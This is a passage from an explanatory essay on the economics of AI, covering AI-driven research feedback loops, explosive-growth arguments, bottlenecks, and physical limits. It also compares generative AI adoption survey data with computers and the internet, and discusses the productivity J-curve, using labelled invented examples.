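Cotra's calculation weakens Naam's claim that there is no acceleration but supports his claim about diminishing returns. If researchers have to work ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, quadrupling it at the same rate of return would require them to work a hundred times as fast. Cotra also agrees that the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She thinks it could grow that quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but Naam's evidence suggests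 that the speed-up won't grow fast enough.

Naam's and Tadepalli's estimates are closer than they look. Naam describes the loop in current data, while Tadepalli's ratios describe the strength it approaches as AI takes over more research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, a loop that is far too weak to sustain itself today can still do so later if automation and efficiency keep improving fast enough.

### From research to the whole economy

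Better AI would not by itself make the economy grow explosively. The best-known argument that it could is Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate, and considered whether it might happen by 2100.

His argument generalizes Kremer's. If AI systems could do people's jobs, an economy could again turn higher output into more workers by building more computers.

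80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office employee. The chip might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips, and the AI systems on those chips could help speed up chip production. Unlike the software loop, this one adds computing power as it runs.

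The economic theory is standard. Suppose, using invented figures, that machines need no workers and that $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year. If the owners reinvest 30 percent of the output, they buy $15 of new machines. After $5 of wear, the stock of machines and its output both grow by 10 percent a year. In today's economy, the same investment brings smaller and smaller gains because new machines need workers, and the number of workers hardly grows.

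Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules this out. These two economists also expect AI capabilities to keep exploding. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
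- People keep spending a large share of their money on what AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The last one looks less essential than the others, since the machines in the example above produce 10 percent growth without any new technology. But the first is hard to meet, because capable AI does little for the economy until firms adopt it.

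Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is not a forecast. At 4.7 percent a year, the economy would double in 15 years, while at 16.6 percent it would become ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They think people who predict double-digit growth would often choose a lower number if they first asked how much richer everyone will be.

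They have also bet that annual growth in inflation-adjusted American output per person will stay below 15 percent through 2033. That is a much safer claim than their essay's. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, they would win the bet even though the essay would have been wrong.

Their view does not contradict Davidson's. He considered a growth rate of 30 percent by 2100, and they explicitly leave open what the economy will look like in 2080 or 2100. Someone could accept both views and expect modest growth until the 2040s and explosive growth after that.

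### How bottlenecks hold back output

Moll and Imas's assumption about spending depends on a general problem with automation. If a product needs several kinds of work and some become nearly free, the others still limit output. The courier firm had this problem because its drivers still had to ring doorbells, however good the route app was.

Farming shows the same effect in a whole economy. In 1900 about two in five American workers were in farming, and now fewer than one in fifty are. Machines made food much cheaper, so people spent more of their income on other things. Farming is now such a small part of the economy that even doubling its productivity would add little to total output. If AI made legal advice and software nearly free, people might likewise spend more on nursing, housing or live music, and growth would depend on how quickly those improved.

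How much a bottleneck slows research depends on whether people can work around it. Suppose AI does 90 percent of research tasks at no cost, and a fixed number of people do the rest. If every task is indispensable, those people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research can speed up at most tenfold. In Tadepalli's central case, more work on automated tasks can partly make up for less work on the others, and the limit rises to about 370-fold. A small change in how replaceable the human tasks are can therefore make the difference between a useful speedup and an explosive one.

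In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list other ways an acceleration could fade. Developers could run short of data, experiments, or computing power to train or run AI systems. AI systems might also become good at research without improving as much in other areas. The two economists did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

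### What would eventually bend the curve

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, however strong the feedback, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the "generation time", the time each cycle of improvement takes, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, but developers need at least a month to train and test it, capability can double at most once a month, which is extremely fast but still exponential. If successive monthly generations were 2, 3 and then 4 times as good as the one before, and so on, growth would be faster than exponential but would still never reach infinity.

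Generation time limits the speed of growth but doesn't set a ceiling. With a fixed number of chips, the software could set one, since every useful calculation takes some minimum amount of computing. Developers don't know how far they are from that minimum. As they approach it, research would bring smaller and smaller improvements, and the ratios estimated from past progress would no longer apply.

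More chips would raise the ceiling, but they need factories, materials and electricity. If world energy use grew at Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year, after about 33 years it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Output could grow for longer if each dollar of output took less energy to produce. Physical limits like this would turn growth into an S-curve even if the feedback loop worked, but energy use could double about twelve times first.

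## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

The case for S-curves is strongest for adoption, because the share of people who use a technology cannot pass 100 percent. The trading firm Citadel Securities relied partly on this when it argued in 2026 that AI would not disrupt the economy suddenly. The speed of AI adoption is harder to determine, because it depends on what counts as using AI and when the count starts.

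### Hybrid corn and the Bass model

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary seed, and American farmers began switching to it in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the seed's spread in each state and in smaller farming districts. The curves accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation, according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*.

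Each curve summarized adoption in one area with three numbers: when it began, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. In Iowa, adoption rose from 10 to 90 percent in about four years. Alabama's farmers started about a decade later than Iowa's. Start dates differed because breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each climate, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most. Farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their profits, and in some areas adoption levelled off well below 100 percent because hybrids added too little to profits.

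Griliches (1960) found the same S-shape for combine harvesters, corn pickers and hay balers, and noted that doctors take up new drugs in a similar way. Griliches later acknowledged that time in his logistic curve was "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises as the years pass and the formula leaves out any improvement in the product or fall in its price. This omission is a bigger problem for AI, which changes every few months, than for corn.

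A logistic curve also needs some users to start with, since its growth depends on how many there already are. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that starts from zero:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, p is the rate at which people adopt independently of others, and q is the strength of imitation. If p is zero, the curve is logistic.

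In a town where 1,000 households will eventually buy a new product, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, 3 percent of them, or 30 households, buy it in the first year. In the second year, the rate rises to 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 4.2 percent, so 41 of the remaining 970 households buy it. The table compares this product with one that most people adopt without waiting for their neighbours (p = 0.25, q = 0.2).

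| Year | Imitated product: new buyers | Total | Independent product: new buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 41 | 71 | 225 | 475 |
| 4 | 70 | 195 | 131 | 787 |
| 6 | 103 | 384 | 54 | 927 |
| 8 | 115 | 612 | 18 | 977 |
| 10 | 89 | 808 | 6 | 993 |

The first product follows an S-curve, and its sales peak in year 8. Sales of the second are highest in the first year and fall from then on, so its adoption has no S-shape. In Bass's model, sales peak when F reaches ½ − p/(2q), so they peak after launch only if q is larger than p. A free product that everyone hears about at once may therefore spread fastest at the start.

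### Shorter lags between invention and use

Technologies also take time to reach each country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, the lag was 45 years. It averaged about 120 years for steam and motor ships and less than ten for the internet. The lag was roughly four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

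Newer technologies have long tended to spread faster than older ones. If AI spreads faster than the personal computer did, that would continue the trend, and it would be remarkable only if AI were well ahead of it.

Adopting a technology soon after its invention doesn't guarantee heavy use. Comin and Martí Mestieri reported in 2018 that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

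### What people report about their own use

The best data for comparing AI with computers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track AI adoption. In each wave, they question about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online. The respondents come from a commercial panel, so they are not a random sample, and the economists weight the answers to match the population. From 1984, workers in a government survey were asked, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The economists ask almost the same question about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that create text, images, audio or video.

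People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. To check for this bias, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent later that year, so any bias is probably small.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39.4 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet reached 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers did so three years after IBM released its PC in 1981. AI had no clear lead at work, where about 28 percent of workers used it for their jobs, compared with 25 percent who used a computer in 1984.

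The economists have since revised the 2024 figures upwards. The table gives their current estimates, from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, two series in FRED, a public database of economic statistics.

| Survey | Adults who use it at all | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
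| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25 percent for computers at the same stage. Bick and colleagues wrote in the 2024 paper that workplace adoption was as fast as the PC's, but in the version published in 2026, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they say it is faster.

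The number of users has nevertheless grown more slowly since the first survey than before it. The share of adults using generative AI rose from almost nothing to 44.6 percent in the 21 months between ChatGPT's release and August 2024, then by another 17 percentage points in the next 21 months. This pattern looks more like the independent product in the Bass example than like hybrid corn. Use at work also rose fastest at the start, then stalled for half a year and picked up again during 2025.

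Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The share who use it at least a few times a year was 21 percent in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* puts it at 45 percent in August 2025, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* puts it at 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Gallup's question covers AI of any kind, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for generative AI.

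Use is lower across richer countries as a whole. ITIF (2026), citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that 36.8 percent of people used generative AI in 2025. Over 75 percent of students had used it, compared with only 14 percent of people aged 55 to 75. The American survey leaves out everyone over 64, which explains some of the difference.

### What firms report

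Surveys of firms give much lower figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives May rates of 39.7 percent in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail. Fortune reports that about a quarter of all businesses used AI by December 2026.

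Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose almost immediately from about 10 to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the old question missed uses such as marketing and accounting. The European Union's survey asks about each of eight AI technologies. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production.

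From that ratio, the St. Louis Fed estimated that about 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice what the new American question found later that year. The remaining gap may exist because the European list reminds managers of uses they would otherwise forget. Combining the old and new American figures into one series would show a false surge in adoption.

Survey estimates of the share of firms in rich countries using AI in 2025 range from about 20 to about 70 percent. The OECD figure that ITIF cites is just over 20 percent, up from 14.2 percent in 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries, in which around 70 percent reported at least some use of AI but only 7 percent called their use significant.

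Firm size explains part of the gap between AI use among workers and among firms. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and they employ many people, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. But in the 2024 survey, the difference in AI use between large and small firms was far too small to explain the whole gap, and Bick and colleagues concluded that people were also using AI on their own at firms that had not officially adopted it.

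### When the clock starts

To compare how fast two technologies spread, researchers have to choose a start date for each. Bick and colleagues use the release of the first mass-market product, which gives 1981 for computers, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. They say in a footnote that they chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

Other start dates are just as defensible. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, which makes AI look even faster. But if the count for AI starts with the neural-network breakthrough of 2012, AI took thirteen years to reach 41 percent of workers. Computers reached about 47 percent in the twelve years after 1981, so by this count AI spread more slowly.

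But that comparison counts AI's years from a research breakthrough and the computer's from a finished product. The computer's equivalent of 2012 might be 1971, when Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor. Thirteen years later, 25 percent of workers used computers, compared with AI's 41 percent thirteen years after 2012. AI is ahead when both are counted from a similar stage, although its lead is much less dramatic when the years of development are included.

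### Devices and networks already in place

AI was also easier to start using than computers or the internet. According to *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, only 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, and the rest had to buy one to use at home. By 2015, 79 percent had one. Early internet users also needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and worked on phones and computers that people already owned.

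Bick and colleagues (2024) found that generative AI use outside work had reached 34 percent after two years, while only 5 percent of adults used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC. At work, where employers rather than users bought the computers, adoption of the two technologies was almost equal in the same data.

Rapid early adoption is weak evidence of a product's future importance when people need no new equipment to use it. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023, got 100 million sign-ups in five days because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts. That does not make it more important than the telephone, which spread much more slowly. How much people use AI after trying it is a better measure of its value to them.

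### Trying AI and relying on it

In the 2024 survey, a third of the people who used generative AI for work had used it every workday in the previous week, and a seventh had not used it that week. On days when they used it, about a fifth spent less than 15 minutes on it.

Daily use has grown faster than occasional use. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of employees in Gallup's surveys who used AI every day doubled from 8 to 16 percent, while the share who used it at least a few times a year rose by a third, from 40 to 53 percent.

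Time spent with AI has grown more modestly. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of work hours that workers said it saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

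Most of the increase in hours of AI use came from new users. Hours per weekly user rose by only about a tenth. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that average weekly hours among people who use AI for work had stayed flat since late 2024. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using AI more, which may still be true if newcomers who use it lightly are pulling the average down.

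For firms, there is a similar difference between having AI and reorganising work around it. A firm can buy subscriptions in an afternoon, but it may need years to retrain staff and redesign jobs. Official statistics mostly miss this investment. The 7 percent of euro area firms that call their use significant are probably a better guide to reorganisation than the 70 percent with some use, though each manager decides what "significant" means.

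The table shows how the comparison changes with these choices.

| What counts | Clocks start | Generative AI | Earlier technology | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 2022 and 1995 | 45% after 2 years | Internet: 20% after 2 years | AI |
| Any use | 2022 and 1981 | 56% after 3 years | Computers: 20% after 3 years | AI |
| Use at work | 2022 and 1981 | 41% after 3 years | Computers: 25% after 3 years | AI |
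| Use at work | 2012 and 1981 | 41% after 13 years | Computers: 47% after 12 years | Computers |
| Daily use at work | 2022 and 1981 | 12% after 3 years | Computers: at most 25% after 3 years | Unclear |
| Significant use by firms | 2022 | 7% in the euro area after 3 years | No comparable figure | Unknown |

Daily use is unclear because the 1984 survey did not ask workers how often they used a computer. If at least half of the workers who used computers did so every day, as secretaries with word processors probably did, daily use of computers matched or exceeded that of AI. AI has clearly gained more users in its first years than computers or the internet did, but it is still an open question whether people and firms came to depend on it faster.

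### How high the ceiling is

Generative AI is used by 62 percent of working-age Americans, so the share of users cannot double again. Internet adoption slowed at about this level. The share of Americans online rose from 20 to 60 percent in about five years, then took two decades to reach 90 percent.

The data on AI don't show where its curve will level off. The share of users grew fastest before August 2024, when it was below 45 percent. A logistic curve rises fastest halfway to its ceiling, so on such a curve the ceiling would be below 90 percent. But in Bass's model, fast growth at launch is compatible with any ceiling, including 100 percent.

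Differences between occupations give a more direct idea of the limits to adoption. In surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 87 percent of computer research scientists used generative AI for work, but only 5 percent of animal caretakers did. Almost everyone in jobs that consist mostly of reading, writing and analysing data may end up using it. The ceiling on adoption across the whole workforce depends on whether AI becomes useful in other jobs too.

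Most of today's students use generative AI and most people over 55 do not, so the share of users will probably keep rising for decades as the students grow older, even if the technology stops improving.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on balance, only 4 percent of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. Firms' short-term plans have been fairly reliable. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), American adoption in the first half of 2025 rose about as much as firms had planned. In the six months to May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau they expected to be using AI within half a year, and by December about a quarter were. Three-year plans are much less reliable, because managers can't know what AI will be able to do by then.

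### Counting users and counting tasks

Even if the number of users stopped growing, people could keep giving AI more of their work. For each occupation, Bick and colleagues took the ten most important tasks from a government database, then asked workers which of these they did and which they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI, but the highest share for any single task was 61 percent, for reading documents for technical information. For some tasks, such as driving trucks and collecting samples from patients, nobody in the survey used it.

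Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their remaining tasks. They suggest that once people have put in the effort to learn AI for an obvious use, they can apply it to other tasks with little extra work.

People can use AI for a task without handing the task over to it. In a survey of more than 2,000 American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, 27 percent of people who used AI at work said it had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21 percent said it had created new ones. Most of the rest presumably use AI to help with work they still do themselves.

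The share of work hours in which people use AI was 6.3 percent in 2026, so it could double almost four times before reaching 100 percent. Reaching 100 percent would not limit the number of tasks AI does, because the figure covers only the time people spend using it. If an accountant takes ten minutes to give an AI system a week of bookkeeping, the survey records ten minutes. If she later gives ten systems a week's work each, AI does ten times as much work while she still counts as one user.

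## The productivity J-curve and why gains arrive late

Firms can use a technology for decades before it makes them much more productive. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example, electricity, in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Economists were then asking why computers had done so little for productivity, and David replied that people in 1900 could have asked the same about electricity.

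### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations a few years later. But in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery.

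In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, all at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and put each machine where a shaft could reach it, even if that was a poor place for the work.

At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organized. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. These gains usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that was still sound.

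Devine (1983) traced the shift from steam to electric power in American manufacturing. Steam engines provided around 80 percent of the capacity for driving machines at the turn of the century. Electric motors had overtaken them by 1920 and provided about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

David found hardly any effect on total factor productivity (output per combined unit of measured labour and capital) before the early 1920s, when slightly more than half the capacity was electric. In manufacturing, total factor productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half the difference.

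David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the productivity surge that came with electrification to a new kind of factory that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. They also point to a cause other than electricity, the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended with the First World War, so wages rose and owners had more reason to reorganise.

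The economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this puzzle Solow's paradox. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, then slowed again about a decade later.

### How hidden investment distorts the figures

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned David's story into a model. To use a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing, a firm has to buy equipment, but also train staff, rewrite procedures, put its data in order and often write its own software. They treat the results of this work as a kind of capital, because the firm pays for them once and benefits for years, as it would with a machine.

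When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the machine as part of the economy's output that year and as an input in the years that follow. When a firm has its own staff redesign a department, statisticians mostly leave the redesign out of both output and inputs. While firms are building this hidden capital, measured productivity is too low because some of what their workers produce is missing from output. Once the hidden capital is in use, it helps to produce goods that statisticians do count, but it is missing from the inputs. The extra goods then look like a gain in efficiency, and measured productivity is too high.

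If measured output and the visible inputs are otherwise steady, the error is roughly

error in measured productivity growth ≈ a·u − b·n

Here u is the growth rate of hidden capital, and n is the growth rate of hidden investment, which is the amount firms add to that capital each year. The share of output that comes from hidden capital is a, and hidden investment as a share of output is b. At first, firms increase their hidden investment quickly but have so little hidden capital that a is close to zero, so the error is negative. Later, investment levels off while hidden capital is still growing, and the error turns positive. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, tracing a J.

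In an invented example, an insurance office has 100 claims handlers, each of whom does $100,000 of work a year. In year 2, 20 of them stop handling claims to sort old files, rewrite procedures for an AI system and train their colleagues. Ten continue with this in year 3, and everyone is back on claims in year 4. Each dollar of this preparation creates a dollar of hidden capital, which does not wear out and brings in 25 cents of extra claims work every year, starting the next year. The handlers are the only visible input.

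| Year | Claims work, $ million | Hidden investment, $ million | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity is the claims work divided by $10 million of labour. True productivity also counts the hidden investment as output and the yield of the hidden capital as an input, so in year 3 it is (9.5 + 1) / (10 + 0.5) = 1. Measured productivity falls by a fifth and then rises by a third in two years, although the office is equally efficient throughout. The office does less claims work early in order to do more later, and it makes up the lost work in year 7.

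If the AI system had been useless, the figures for year 2 would have been the same. A dip shows that a firm is putting effort into something statisticians don't count, but it doesn't show that the effort will raise productivity later.

### The estimate for computers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level once they counted the hidden capital connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred the amount of this capital from the stock market. If investors value firms with a lot of software at far more than the software cost, the difference suggests that the firms have built something valuable around it. But share prices also reflect monopoly power and investors' optimism, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well investors value these firms.

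In the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so it widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Decades after businesses first bought computers, official figures were on average still understating productivity growth and had not yet begun to overstate it. Firms kept investing in new software, which added to the hidden investment. If AI systems continue to change every few months, firms may have to redo their procedures so often that the upswing is similarly slow to appear.

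The hidden capital is also a weak explanation for the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. The gap of 11.3 percent had built up before then, so the official figures were too low in the earlier years of faster growth as well.

### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson (2025), looked for J-curves in individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau and used two datasets. The first was a 2021 survey of plant managers, drawn from a government sample of about a tenth of the country's roughly 300,000 manufacturing plants; 68 percent of recipients replied. The second covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017.

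The survey came before ChatGPT, so it covered systems that inspect products with cameras, forecast sales or predict when a machine will need repair. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. They also found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so the dip probably isn't just due to struggling plants trying it sooner.

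McElheran and colleagues combined the managers' answers into an index of AI use and estimated how productivity differed when the index was one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Difference in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar size, equipment, management and other technology | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants in 2021 that used more AI because they did not lack AI expertise | 44% lower |

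Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm. To try to correct for this bias, McElheran and colleagues based the last comparison on managers' answers about what was holding AI back. Plants whose managers did not cite a lack of AI expertise used more AI. If that expertise affects a plant's productivity only through its use of AI, the comparison isolates the effect of AI.

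Nobody can fully check that assumption. The 44 percent estimate applies to plants that would adopt AI only if they already had the expertise, not to a typical factory. These plants make up about 3 percent of the sample, and most had not digitised much of their information. The corresponding loss of profit, about $11 million a year, would wipe out an average plant's entire profit. McElheran and colleagues say they did not aim for definitive causal estimates, and in December 2025 they removed the phrase "causal evidence" from the abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. The losses of 1 to 2 percent better reflect what most adopters experienced.

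Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster in sales, jobs and output per worker over those four years than firms that had not used it. Younger businesses did best. Among younger plants, a one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity. Firms that were trying to enter new markets or launch new products also had smaller initial losses.

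Older firms lost more when they adopted AI and gained less afterwards. In plants at least 25 years old, managers who brought in AI often gave up practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this explains about half of these plants' losses.

The recovery is less certain than the dip. The growth figures exclude firms that failed before 2021, which makes early adoption look safer than it was. A firm that loses 2 percent and then grows 2 percent more than its competitors has only caught up with them. McElheran and colleagues did not know what year each business adopted AI, so they could not say when the gains outweighed the losses.

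McElheran and colleagues also explain the dip differently from the 2021 model, which treats it as a measurement error. They attribute much of it to real disruption. Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods waiting between machines, bought more robots and cut jobs. A plant that produces less for a few years may learn from it, but it has no hidden asset that better accounting would reveal.

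### American productivity since 2019

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the productivity gains from AI had become visible in national figures. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and thought the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

The official figures were lower. The table shows average annual growth in the US private nonfarm business sector, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

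| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Brynjolfsson's estimate looks better if the year runs from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Output per hour rose 2.5 percent over that period, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which repeats the Bureau's figures.

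Total factor productivity is the better test, because output per hour also rises when firms give workers more equipment, even if hidden capital is not yet producing gains. Of the 2.2 percent growth in output per hour in 2025, about 0.9 points came from more equipment and software per hour worked and 0.4 from a more skilled workforce. Total factor productivity contributed only 0.8 points, about half as much as in 2024. Brynjolfsson could reply that heavy hidden investment was still holding down the measured figure. That may be true, but it would mean that firms were still mainly investing.

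Growth in output per hour varied widely between quarters in 2026. The Bureau cut its first-quarter estimate from an annual rate of 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported. Third-quarter growth was 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth averaged the same rate from late 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Productivity growth has therefore improved, but the latest year, when more people used AI than ever, was no better than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT.

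Revisions to productivity data make a small effect of AI hard to detect. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked between spring 2024 and autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with the first figures for the last quarter of 2025, this raised the estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

Single quarters are even less reliable. When the Bureau first reported growth of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked it to heavy investment in AI. The Productivity Institute warned that one quarter is not a trend and that swings in trade had distorted the first half of the year. The Bureau later raised the figure to 5.2 percent, and growth in the next quarter was 1.8 percent.

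### Other explanations for the improvement

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in December 2025 that productivity growth had risen before AI could have been the cause. The timing supports him, and there are other possible causes. Labour shortages after the pandemic gave firms a reason to automate with older technology, and many workers moved to better-paid jobs where they may have produced more. In early 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, updated Solow's remark, saying that AI was everywhere except in the economic data.

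Part of the improvement may not be real. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* lists miscounted immigrant labour as one possible cause. If statisticians miss some of the hours immigrants work but count what they produce, measured output per hour will be too high.

Surveys of workers by Bick and colleagues give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. The share of work hours that workers reported saving with AI rose by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years. If workers turned every saved hour into output, that would add about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, or about half of the improvement over the previous business cycle. But many people probably use some of the saved time to take a longer break or finish early.

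The same reports don't look much like a J-curve. Time saved rose fastest in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, from almost nothing to 1.6 percent of work hours. However, workers reporting the time a chatbot saved them are unlikely to subtract the weeks colleagues spent on training or reorganising the firm's data.

### What the J-curve has to predict

Supporters of the J-curve can use it to explain any absence of gains. If productivity stays flat, they can say that firms are still investing, and if it rises, that those investments have begun to produce gains. To test the idea, they have to say in advance what results would count against it.

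The model requires hidden investment. To look for it, researchers could ask firms how many hours staff spend on training and redesign, then check a few years later whether the firms that spent the most hours gained the most. National figures offer only a hint of this investment. Software investment grew by 11.1 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than any other kind, and the Bureau treats it as a sign of AI adoption, as Indeed Hiring Lab reports. But statisticians already count most of this software as capital, so it isn't hidden.

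Few euro area firms call their use of AI significant, which suggests that many have hardly started to reorganise. A firm that has bought some subscriptions and changed nothing else will see neither the initial fall in productivity that the J-curve describes nor the later rise. If most firms are like this, the J-curve isn't needed to explain why gains from AI are small.

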